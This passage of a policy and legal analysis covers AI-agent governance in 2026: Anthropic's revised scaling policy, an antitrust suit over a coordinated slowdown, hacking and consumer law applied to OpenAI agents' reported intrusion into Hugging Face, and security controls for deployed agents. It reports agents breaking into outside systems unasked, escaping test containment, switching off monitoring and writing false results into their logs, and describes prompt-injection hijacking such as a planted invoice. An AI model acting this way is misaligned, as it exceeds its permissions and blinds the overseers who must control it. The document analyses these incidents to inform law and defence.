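But several circumstances made that choice easier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new product to sell, and it was under close public scrutiny after the July intrusion. An agent that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest was closer to the public's. The choice would be harder with a model that pleases paying customers but endangers strangers.

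OpenAI also set the standard that Astra failed to meet. If OpenAI had lowered that standard and released the model, outsiders might never have known. Pre-release approval would move the release decision to a government body, while a reporting duty could leave it with the company but require the company to disclose the test results.

### Promises that can be withdrawn

Anthropic's change to its policy on dangerous capabilities is the clearest example of a company revising a promise that had become hard to keep. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. GovAI explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous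 AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of what it described as a "voluntary framework", dropping the unilateral commitment to pause. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

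Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still provides for risk reports, external reviews of those reports and a roadmap for safety work. It also has an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. Frequent revision may keep a policy up to date with the technology, but it makes the policy harder for outsiders to rely on.

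Many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had kept a version of the commitment for more than two years, and it announced the change openly and explained it, so those who concluded that developers' safety promises were worth nothing went too far. But customers and regulators had no way to hold the company to the original terms.

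If one company pauses and less careful rivals take its place, the pause may do little for public safety, so Anthropic's decision to drop its promise could be sensible. But Anthropic's reasoning also strengthens the case for a rule that binds those rivals, as does its statement about the lack of regulation.

Governments also withdraw rules. The International Bar Association notes that Donald Trump largely dismantled Joe Biden's AI safeguards soon after returning to office in 2025. Oversight that depends on a president's orders may last no longer than a company's policy. A statute is usually harder to undo, and companies cannot exempt themselves from it when competition intensifies.

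### Agreements to slow down and competition law

If companies cannot slow down alone, they could agree to slow down together, but competition law, known as antitrust law in the United States, is an obstacle. It generally lets each company decide how fast to develop its products but restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. Like an agreement to limit production, an agreement to delay better models could harm customers, in this case by leaving them with worse products for the same price.

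This problem reached court in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging companies to cooperate on slowing development in favour of stronger safety measures. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, in a federal court in northern California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*.

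Huamani explains that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement and that slower progress would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

These are allegations, and publicly agreeing with an essay does not necessarily mean agreeing to delay products. The defendants could reply that OpenAI, by Gangwar's account, launched two more GPT-6 models after 12 September. Still, the threat of such a suit could discourage executives from discussing a slowdown at all. The suit also complicates the claim that customers will reward caution, because these customers sued to prevent a joint slowdown.

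Amodei had anticipated the legal risk. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated or at least enabled talks between companies, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. The two positions are partly compatible, because companies can often share test methods or warnings about security flaws without limiting what they sell. Promising to delay the next generation of models is much riskier legally, so a waiver would matter most there.

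A waiver would also leave the companies to decide among themselves how slowly to go and which safeguards to adopt. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argues that "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies should not control AI safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that his clients do not oppose companies asking Congress, the White House or a government agency to develop regulation. A public rule could impose the same delay on every developer without a private agreement between them, although the government would have to decide how much delay the risk justified.

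### Companies that have asked for oversight

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in asking for government involvement. The International Bar Association reports that in September Altman said OpenAI would welcome safety requirements for developers of frontier models. Amodei called for a slower pace and wanted the government to enable talks between developers. Hassabis and Musk supported Amodei's proposals, but supporting cooperation between companies does not amount to asking for a regulator. The July statement did call for government action, but the employees who signed it did so as individuals and did not commit their employers.

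Critics suspect that large companies favour rules that would burden smaller competitors more than themselves. Even so, the companies' requests for regulation are useful evidence about the pressure to move quickly, because they come from people who make decisions under it. They are weaker evidence that a company had no choice but to move quickly, since its executives benefit from blaming rivals for a pace they set themselves.

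## What existing computer-crime, security and consumer law covers

Companies and people who build or use AI agents must already obey laws on hacking, data security and honest dealing with customers. The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers a person who uses an agent to break into a computer, but probably not a developer whose agents break in unasked, because its offences depend on what a person knew or intended. Consumer law can apply without proof that anyone meant to hack, and regulators turned to it in 2026.

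### The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA applies to "protected computers", a term that covers almost any device connected to the internet. Four of its offences matter most for agents, and *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses them in relation to the July intrusions.

| Offence | What the person must do | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access, and obtain information | Intentional access |
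| Fraud, section 1030(a)(4) | Access a computer in the same way to further a fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
| Intentional damage, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Transmit a program, code or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorization and cause damage as a result | Intentional access and recklessness about the damage |

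Courts have read "authorization" narrowly. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren v. United States*, people exceed authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as restricted files, but not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* that collecting publicly available data is not access without authorization.

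State of mind is harder to establish for an agent than for a human intruder. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

### Whose access counts: Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit has ruled on who "accesses" a website when an agent visits it for a user. The case concerns the assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. When a user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

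Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

Amazon won at first. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that on 9 March Judge Maxine Chesney granted it a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending trial, because the user's permission could not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit had ruled similarly in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the court held a website could shut out a third party even when users had willingly shared their passwords with it.

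On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges reasoned that this word refers to people and organisations. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an AI browser.

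MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the court to reconsider its ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon has lost its injunction but could still win the case, which the ruling sent back to the trial court for further proceedings.

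The decision covers a limited set of facts. The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Ropes & Gray suggest the result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. The CFAA could then treat two agents differently because of where their software runs, even if they did the same shopping for the same customer.

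Website owners can still enforce their terms of service. After LinkedIn failed to stop hiQ under the CFAA, it won a breach-of-contract ruling, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. Commenting on McCarthy's analysis, law professor Eric Goldman points out that the ruling in Perplexity's case may leave its users, rather than the company, exposed to legal claims. The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in that case, welcomed the ruling because users operate the tool.

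### Four cases under the Act

According to Cohen and colleagues, no court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system causes an intrusion that no person directed. The conclusions below are based on the wording of the offences and on rulings about other technology.

| Case | Unauthorized access | State of mind | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person orders an agent to hack | Yes, by the person through the agent | The order shows intent | The person commits an offence |
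| An attacker hijacks an agent | Probably, by the attacker through the agent | The attacker acts intentionally, but the owner and developer do not | Only the attacker commits an offence |
| An agent exceeds what its user allowed | Depends on what the computer's owner permits | The user did not intend the act | Probably no offence |
| A developer's agent breaks in unasked | Yes, though it is unclear whether the developer did the accessing | Nobody ordered or intended the intrusion | Probably no offence |

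**A person orders an agent to hack.** A thief who tells an agent to break into a company's payroll system is in much the same legal position as one who runs an ordinary hacking program. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning helps the prosecution because it treats the agent as a tool and its user as the intruder. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to break into computers.

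People who give an agent vague orders are harder to prosecute. Suppose a salesman asks his agent for a list of a rival's customers, and the agent hacks into the rival's computers to get it. A prosecutor would have to show that the salesman intended the hacking, or at least knew about it and let it continue.

**An attacker hijacks an agent.** In the example of the false electricity invoice, the attacker sends an email, as anyone may, and the household assistant makes the payment with the owner's valid credentials. The attacker never logs in to the victim's accounts, but a prosecutor could argue that he accessed the account through the assistant. Ordinary fraud law would also apply. If the planted text makes an agent delete files or install software, the offence of intentional damage may fit better because it depends on transmitting a command and does not mention access.

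The owner and developer lack the intent the CFAA requires, however careless they were. The law therefore lets police pursue the attacker but does not require anyone to build an agent that is harder to hijack.

**An agent exceeds what its user allowed.** Under the CFAA, authorization depends on whether the computer's owner permitted the access, and the user's wishes matter only indirectly. In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, law professor Kerr (2026) argues that someone who uses another person's password has authorization only while acting as that person's agent. He compares this to giving an employee a house key to feed the pets, where the owner's permission determines whether an entry is a trespass.

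If an American court applied Kerr's test to the Australian gym booking, it might find that the AI agent lost its authorization when it removed another customer from the waiting list. But a prosecution would probably fail to prove the required state of mind, because the user did not intend the removal and the Ninth Circuit does not treat software as a person who can commit the offence. *Van Buren* narrows the law further, because an assistant allowed to read a whole mailbox does not enter an off-limits area when it misuses a message it finds there.

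**A developer's agent breaks in unasked.** The Hugging Face intrusion clearly involved access without permission, and OpenAI, unlike Perplexity, cannot point to a customer who asked for the access. Intent is harder to establish. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today".

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer also quoted by Johnson, thinks the defence weakens with each intrusion. He argues that only the first company could say it had no idea its agents might do this, so a repeat is "at a minimum knowing". His argument has some force against OpenAI, whose agents had reached the internet without permission in May. But knowing that a test might go wrong is closer to recklessness than to intending a particular break-in.

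Cohen and colleagues suggest that the offence of reckless damage could offer a way around this. A company could be reckless, they argue, if it tested a model's hacking skills with safeguards switched off and some connection to the internet. But the offence still requires intentional access, and recklessness is enough only for the damage.

Their two precedents have the same weakness, which is that both defendants had deliberately sent software into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its agents contained. In *United States v. Morris*, a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused unintended damage.

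### Ohm's account of the gaps

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, described this problem to a Senate homeland security subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's agents. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

US law can hold a company criminally liable for what its employees do at work, because a court can attribute an employee's intent to the employer. Some of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but the law does not recognise an AI agent's reasoning as intent. A court therefore could not attribute criminal intent to OpenAI unless one of its staff had it.

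Ohm named negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair or deceptive practices as possible ways to hold companies accountable under existing law, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). He told Liu that clear legislation would be preferable because, without it, courts would have to work through "a lot of confusing case law".

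The CFAA already has a private right of action, though Ohm suggested adding one to let consumers sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Under section 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss "by reason of a violation" may sue the violator for compensation or a court order. Most claimants must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which a company that had to rebuild its servers could probably do.

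But section 1030(g) requires a violation, so a victim faces the same problem of intent as a prosecutor. The section also bars claims for negligent software design, the most obvious alternative. Ohm is right that victims of an intrusion no one asked for may have no remedy under the CFAA, although the right to sue already exists. An amendment would help them only if it removed the need to prove intent. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, has since proposed a bill with Chris Murphy that would make developers liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).

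A California case will test whether state law goes further. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST relies on the CDAFA, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer, its contents or its systems. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that LASST also cites a state law, in force since January, that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

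That law removes a defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. The words about causing access may help LASST, because they fit a company that launched the agents better than the CFAA's wording does. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

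### Consumer protection and public nuisance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if a statement or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Neither test requires proof that the company intended harm.

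A developer might deceive customers by advertising safeguards that it had switched off. Unfairness could cover people who had never read the company's promises, such as a Hugging Face user whose private data the agents copied. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It first obtains an order, and can seek penalties if the company breaks that order. A company that promises little about safety is also harder to accuse of deception than one that publishes detailed commitments.

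The FTC has begun to use this power on agent safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, as CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, as Axios (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena demands evidence and does not mean the agency has found a violation. But it can compel a company to hand over internal records, which OpenAI's invited investigators could not do.

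California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants a court order to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on how the court counted violations. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring it to $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but counting every misled customer could make it enormous.

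According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times. Agents had entered systems at dozens of other organisations and in some cases reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

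The nuisance claim avoids the main weakness of the CFAA because it concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing created for the public. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from "OpenAI's unsafe experiments". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

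The case also shows that an investigation under general law can be slow. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. According to the complaint, the company responded mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

### British and European law

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar gap. Its basic hacking offence requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorised. Another offence covers recklessness about damaging a computer's operation, but only when the offender knows the act is unauthorised. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore asks whether it should be a crime to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm.

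EU law likewise requires member states to criminalise intentional hacking, but it also imposes security duties that apply regardless of intent. The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in important sectors to manage their cybersecurity risks and notify authorities of serious incidents. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. These laws could require a hospital to restrict its agents' permissions or a manufacturer to fix a flaw in an agent product. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover a research prototype that its developer never puts on the market.

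### The case for using existing law first

Opponents of new legislation argue that general laws already apply to AI and that legislators should wait until those laws have demonstrably failed. R Street's *Testimony in Review*, which covers its analyst Adam Thierer's 2025 testimony to Congress, quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office in support. The office said that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Many Republicans hold a similar view. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

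Recent events support the argument. Little more than four months after the intrusion, OpenAI faced a federal investigation and a state lawsuit, and neither required a new statute. General laws also cover companies and technologies that legislators did not foresee. The CFAA also shows the risk of hasty drafting. Security researchers criticised it for years as too broad, and the Ninth Circuit had to read it narrowly to protect people who shop with an AI browser. If Congress removed the intent requirement altogether, an office worker whose agent misunderstood an instruction could be guilty of a crime.

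The argument is strongest for consumer law, which courts have not yet had time to apply to these intrusions. If California wins an order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, the case for new duties on other developers will be weaker. If the court finds that testing failures are neither a nuisance nor a deception, opponents of new duties will have the proof they asked for that existing law has a gap. Either result could take years, and METR has already documented dozens of incidents across the industry.

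Waiting makes less sense for the gap in the CFAA. The statute's text requires intentional access, and a former senior prosecutor would not bring a charge under it. Congress could address that gap, for example by creating an offence for companies that recklessly let hacking-capable agents escape from tests, without changing the law for people who use agents to shop or book a gym class.

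## Security requirements for agents in use

Security requirements aim to fill a gap in hacking law by making AI agents harder to hijack while in use in homes and businesses. They apply mainly to the deployer, who decides what an agent can access, and to the suppliers whose software makes restrictions possible. In the United States, the federal standards written specifically for agents are voluntary. The European Union has put some of the same controls into law, but companies do not have to comply until December 2027 at the earliest.

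### Six controls and their costs

Government guidance on agents centres on six controls: a verifiable identity for each agent, the least access its task needs, human approval of irreversible actions, logs, tests against hijacking, and a way to stop the agent. In its January request for information, NIST grouped security controls by where they operate. Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, suppliers and deployers can restrict the software around it, and people can approve its actions. Restrictions outside the model can still work when an attacker gets past its training.

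If an agent logs in with its owner's password, a bank or an office network cannot tell the two apart. NIST therefore recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system operating them. A deployer can then cut off an agent without locking out its owner, and a bank can tell which of them made a disputed payment. This adds administrative work, because a company may have to issue and withdraw credentials for thousands of short-lived agents. Identification also lets websites turn agents away, as Amazon wanted to do with Perplexity's shopping assistant.

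A hijacked agent still has valid credentials, so verifying identity alone doesn't prevent hijacking. Checking only the agent's permissions can also fail. In an example from the Australian-led guidance, an employee who isn't allowed to delete firewall logs gets an agent to delete them for him. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. The remedy is to check the requester's rights as well as the agent's.

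Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage when another safeguard fails. A household assistant needs to read bills and pay known companies, but its owner could withhold permission to delete mail or pay anyone new. A false invoice might still fool the model, but the payment would not go through. However, the assistant also couldn't pay a new plumber. Narrow permissions are harder to set for an agent than for ordinary software because the agent works out its steps as it goes, so the deployer can't list them in advance. Granting access for one task and then withdrawing it helps, though it takes more work to set up.

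Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing software. It could have saved the Australian gym customer's place on the waiting list, which the agent could not restore. But approvals use up the time an agent was meant to save. If an agent took 500 actions a day and its owner spent ten seconds checking each one, the checks would take more than 80 minutes a day.

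People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI* compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login prompts until he approves one to make them stop. It recommends asking only about rare steps with serious consequences. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* also links "consent fatigue" to agents that act at high speed. A hijacked agent could mislead even an attentive owner by describing a fraudulent transfer as the electricity bill, so the approval screen should take the payee and amount directly from the payment system. Deployers can also make more actions reversible, for example by holding payments for an hour. NIST asked in its request how well existing systems could undo an agent's actions.

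A log records what an agent read, what it did and who told it to. A deployer needs it to notice a problem, repair the damage and establish who was responsible, though it prevents little by itself. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, since agents in OpenAI's July tests put false commands or results into about 7% of their transcripts. Someone also has to act on warnings, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in June. Logs also threaten privacy. A full log of the household assistant would contain copies of the family's mail, which a thief could steal.

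Testers can find weaknesses for suppliers to fix by attacking an agent with planted instructions before it goes into use and after each significant change. But a low failure rate gives less protection than it seems to, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Attacks on the most resistant model in the public prompt-injection contest succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success with 200 messages and a 99% chance with 1,000. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one message will probably resist a near-copy, but attackers can vary their approach.

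Test results may also fail to carry over to a new setting. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic improved its vending-machine agent with better models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Training an agent to be more suspicious may also make it ignore a supplier's genuine notice of new bank details.

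A deployer can stop an agent by ending its program, withdrawing its credentials or cutting its network connection. This limits the harm only if someone notices in time and the agent hasn't moved its work to another machine. Stopping an agent midway can also cause harm, for instance if it has cancelled a traveller's flight but not yet booked the replacement. A company that depends on agents needs another way to do the work while the agents are off.

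### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They used one of the company's own AI tools, but most of their methods were older. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the incident report that Binance published on 3 November. In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed the malware and gave him a new machine and new login details, but by then the attackers knew what he worked on and with whom. In September, they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, on behalf of a fictitious company. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, they asked him to download a coding test that contained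 malware.

On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes, they had taken 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP from five internet-connected wallets before moving on to bitcoin and other currencies. Binance promised to cover all customer losses. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets.

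Constantin doesn't explain how the attackers used the AI tool. They may have given it orders while posing as the engineer, or planted instructions for it to read. It is also unclear whether the tool could do enough on its own to count as an agent. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that the company's account is preliminary and does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft. The table applies the six controls to the steps Binance reported.

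| Control | Where it could have helped | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | On 20 October, by letting other systems distinguish the tool's requests from the engineer's | The attackers controlled a real employee's computer |
| Least access | On 20 October, by denying the tool any power over other developers' systems | The attackers could have looked for another route |
| Human approval | On 20 October, if the two developers had to confirm changes to their systems | Approval by the engineer with the compromised computer would have been worthless |
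| Logs | Between 20 and 29 October, by revealing the takeover | Someone had to notice and respond |
| Tests against hijacking | On 20 October, if the attackers used planted instructions | Tests do little against someone posing as an authorised user |
| A means of stopping the tool | On 20 October, if staff noticed in time | The theft itself relied on a script and stolen credentials |

Limiting an agent's access is the requirement most relevant to the reported attack. If the tool had had no control over the two developers' systems, it could not have helped the attackers take them over, whatever instructions it received. The attackers spent five months on the operation and might have found another way in, but each further attempt would have given Binance another chance to catch them.

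The six controls do not address the fake interviews, the malware or the theft of credentials. The script that took the money acted on a wallet service, and limiting how much that service could pay out within a few minutes might have saved more money than any rule about AI. The security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. Binance's response was also conventional. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

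The theft is a good reason for companies to protect internal AI tools as carefully as the accounts of senior technical staff. It is weaker support for a separate security law on agents, because such a law might not have covered the wallet service. A law that covered only agents sold to customers would not have covered the AI tool either.

### American standards since February 2026

CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. The initiative has a commercial purpose as well as a protective one, because NIST feared companies would be slow to adopt agents they could not trust or connect to other systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)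 describes the planned guidelines as voluntary and says NIST is also developing security evaluations, partly to help consumers compare products.

*Agent Security RFI*, a response to CAISI's request for information, explains why deployers might want security standards for agents. Ordinary software follows predefined instructions, but an organisation that uses an agent must also trust the agent's judgement. The response predicts that without mature security frameworks, adoption will either stall because organisations are too cautious or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction.

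NIST began its work on agent identity with *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks how an organisation might identify its agents, what information an agent's identity should include, and whether existing standards for managing access need adapting. NIST took comments on the paper until April. A series of blog posts followed. The second, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in late October.

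More detailed advice came after the summer's intrusions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is the work of NIST and two agencies responsible for national security and cybersecurity. It calls AI "super intelligence" and credits NIST's part to a centre that appears to be CAISI under a new name. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting and containing them, recovering and reporting. Among other things, it advises operators to:

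- give an agent only the access its task needs;
- route its network traffic through a monitored gateway, to a list of approved destinations where possible;
- restrict communication between agents to intended channels;
- build ways to block or end an agent's activity quickly;
- assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in how people have set up their systems.

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the three agencies say they may also apply to deployers. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by its operator. They treat actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, because the agent is following orders, even if they are an attacker's. An assistant that paid a false invoice on an attacker's instructions would therefore fall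 outside the definition, while one that cancelled a colleague's restaurant booking without being told to might fall within it if the action were significant enough. Hijacking can still count as a cybersecurity incident under a separate federal definition. A deployer may not know at first which kind of incident it faces, so it needs the same logs and means of stopping the agent for both.

On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft list of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, with a focus on agents. Comments are open until 18 December. The draft is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary. Deployers can use it to plan their defences, but it doesn't specify how much security is enough.

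### Guidance from allied governments and Singapore

The joint guidance from American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies is aimed more directly at organisations that deploy agents. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval. Its example of a purchasing agent compromised through a minor tool shows why deployers have to examine everything connected to an agent. Testing only the underlying model would not reveal such a weakness.

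Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body that oversees digital industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their powers in advance, decide when a person must approve an action, test and monitor agents, and train the people who use them. It warns that people may trust an agent too readily because it has performed well before. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

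The framework starts at an earlier stage than the American advice on incidents, with an organisation's decision on whether to use an agent for a task at all. For example, a bank standing order can pay a fixed monthly rent without reading any mail that an attacker might have written.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Pillsbury expects the new voluntary standards for agents to influence government purchasing requirements and the actions of financial supervisors, which would give companies a stronger reason to follow them. It advises institutions to help shape the standards before that happens.

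The government can set security requirements quickly through its purchasing contracts because this needs no new law. The US Defense Department already requires many contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet NIST's security requirements. A future contract could require separate credentials for a supplier's agents, or logs that the agents can't alter. But these terms apply only to companies that want the contract. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms, which could make it difficult for them to compete.

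Industry regulators can apply existing rules to agents. New York's financial regulator, for instance, requires the companies it licenses to give users only the access to sensitive systems that their jobs require. If the regulator treated an agent as a kind of user, a bank that gave its agent access to every customer's account could face enforcement. Such a rule would not apply to businesses outside regulated industries.

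A statute can order companies to follow a standard or reward them for doing so. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as NIST's. Relying on an outside standard lets experts update the details without a new vote in the legislature. It also gives them considerable influence over what the law means in practice, so it matters how much the industry controls the drafting of the standard.

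Courts can use a standard as evidence of reasonable care in negligence suits. Compliance usually helps the defendant, but it may not be enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most of the industry did not supply them. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not excuse giving an agent unlimited access to payments by showing that its competitors did the same. A court can rule on this only after someone has been harmed and sued.

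### The EU AI Act's duties on high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as some forms of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. It sets transparency rules for certain other systems, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI, and places few requirements on most of the rest. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties for the models themselves.

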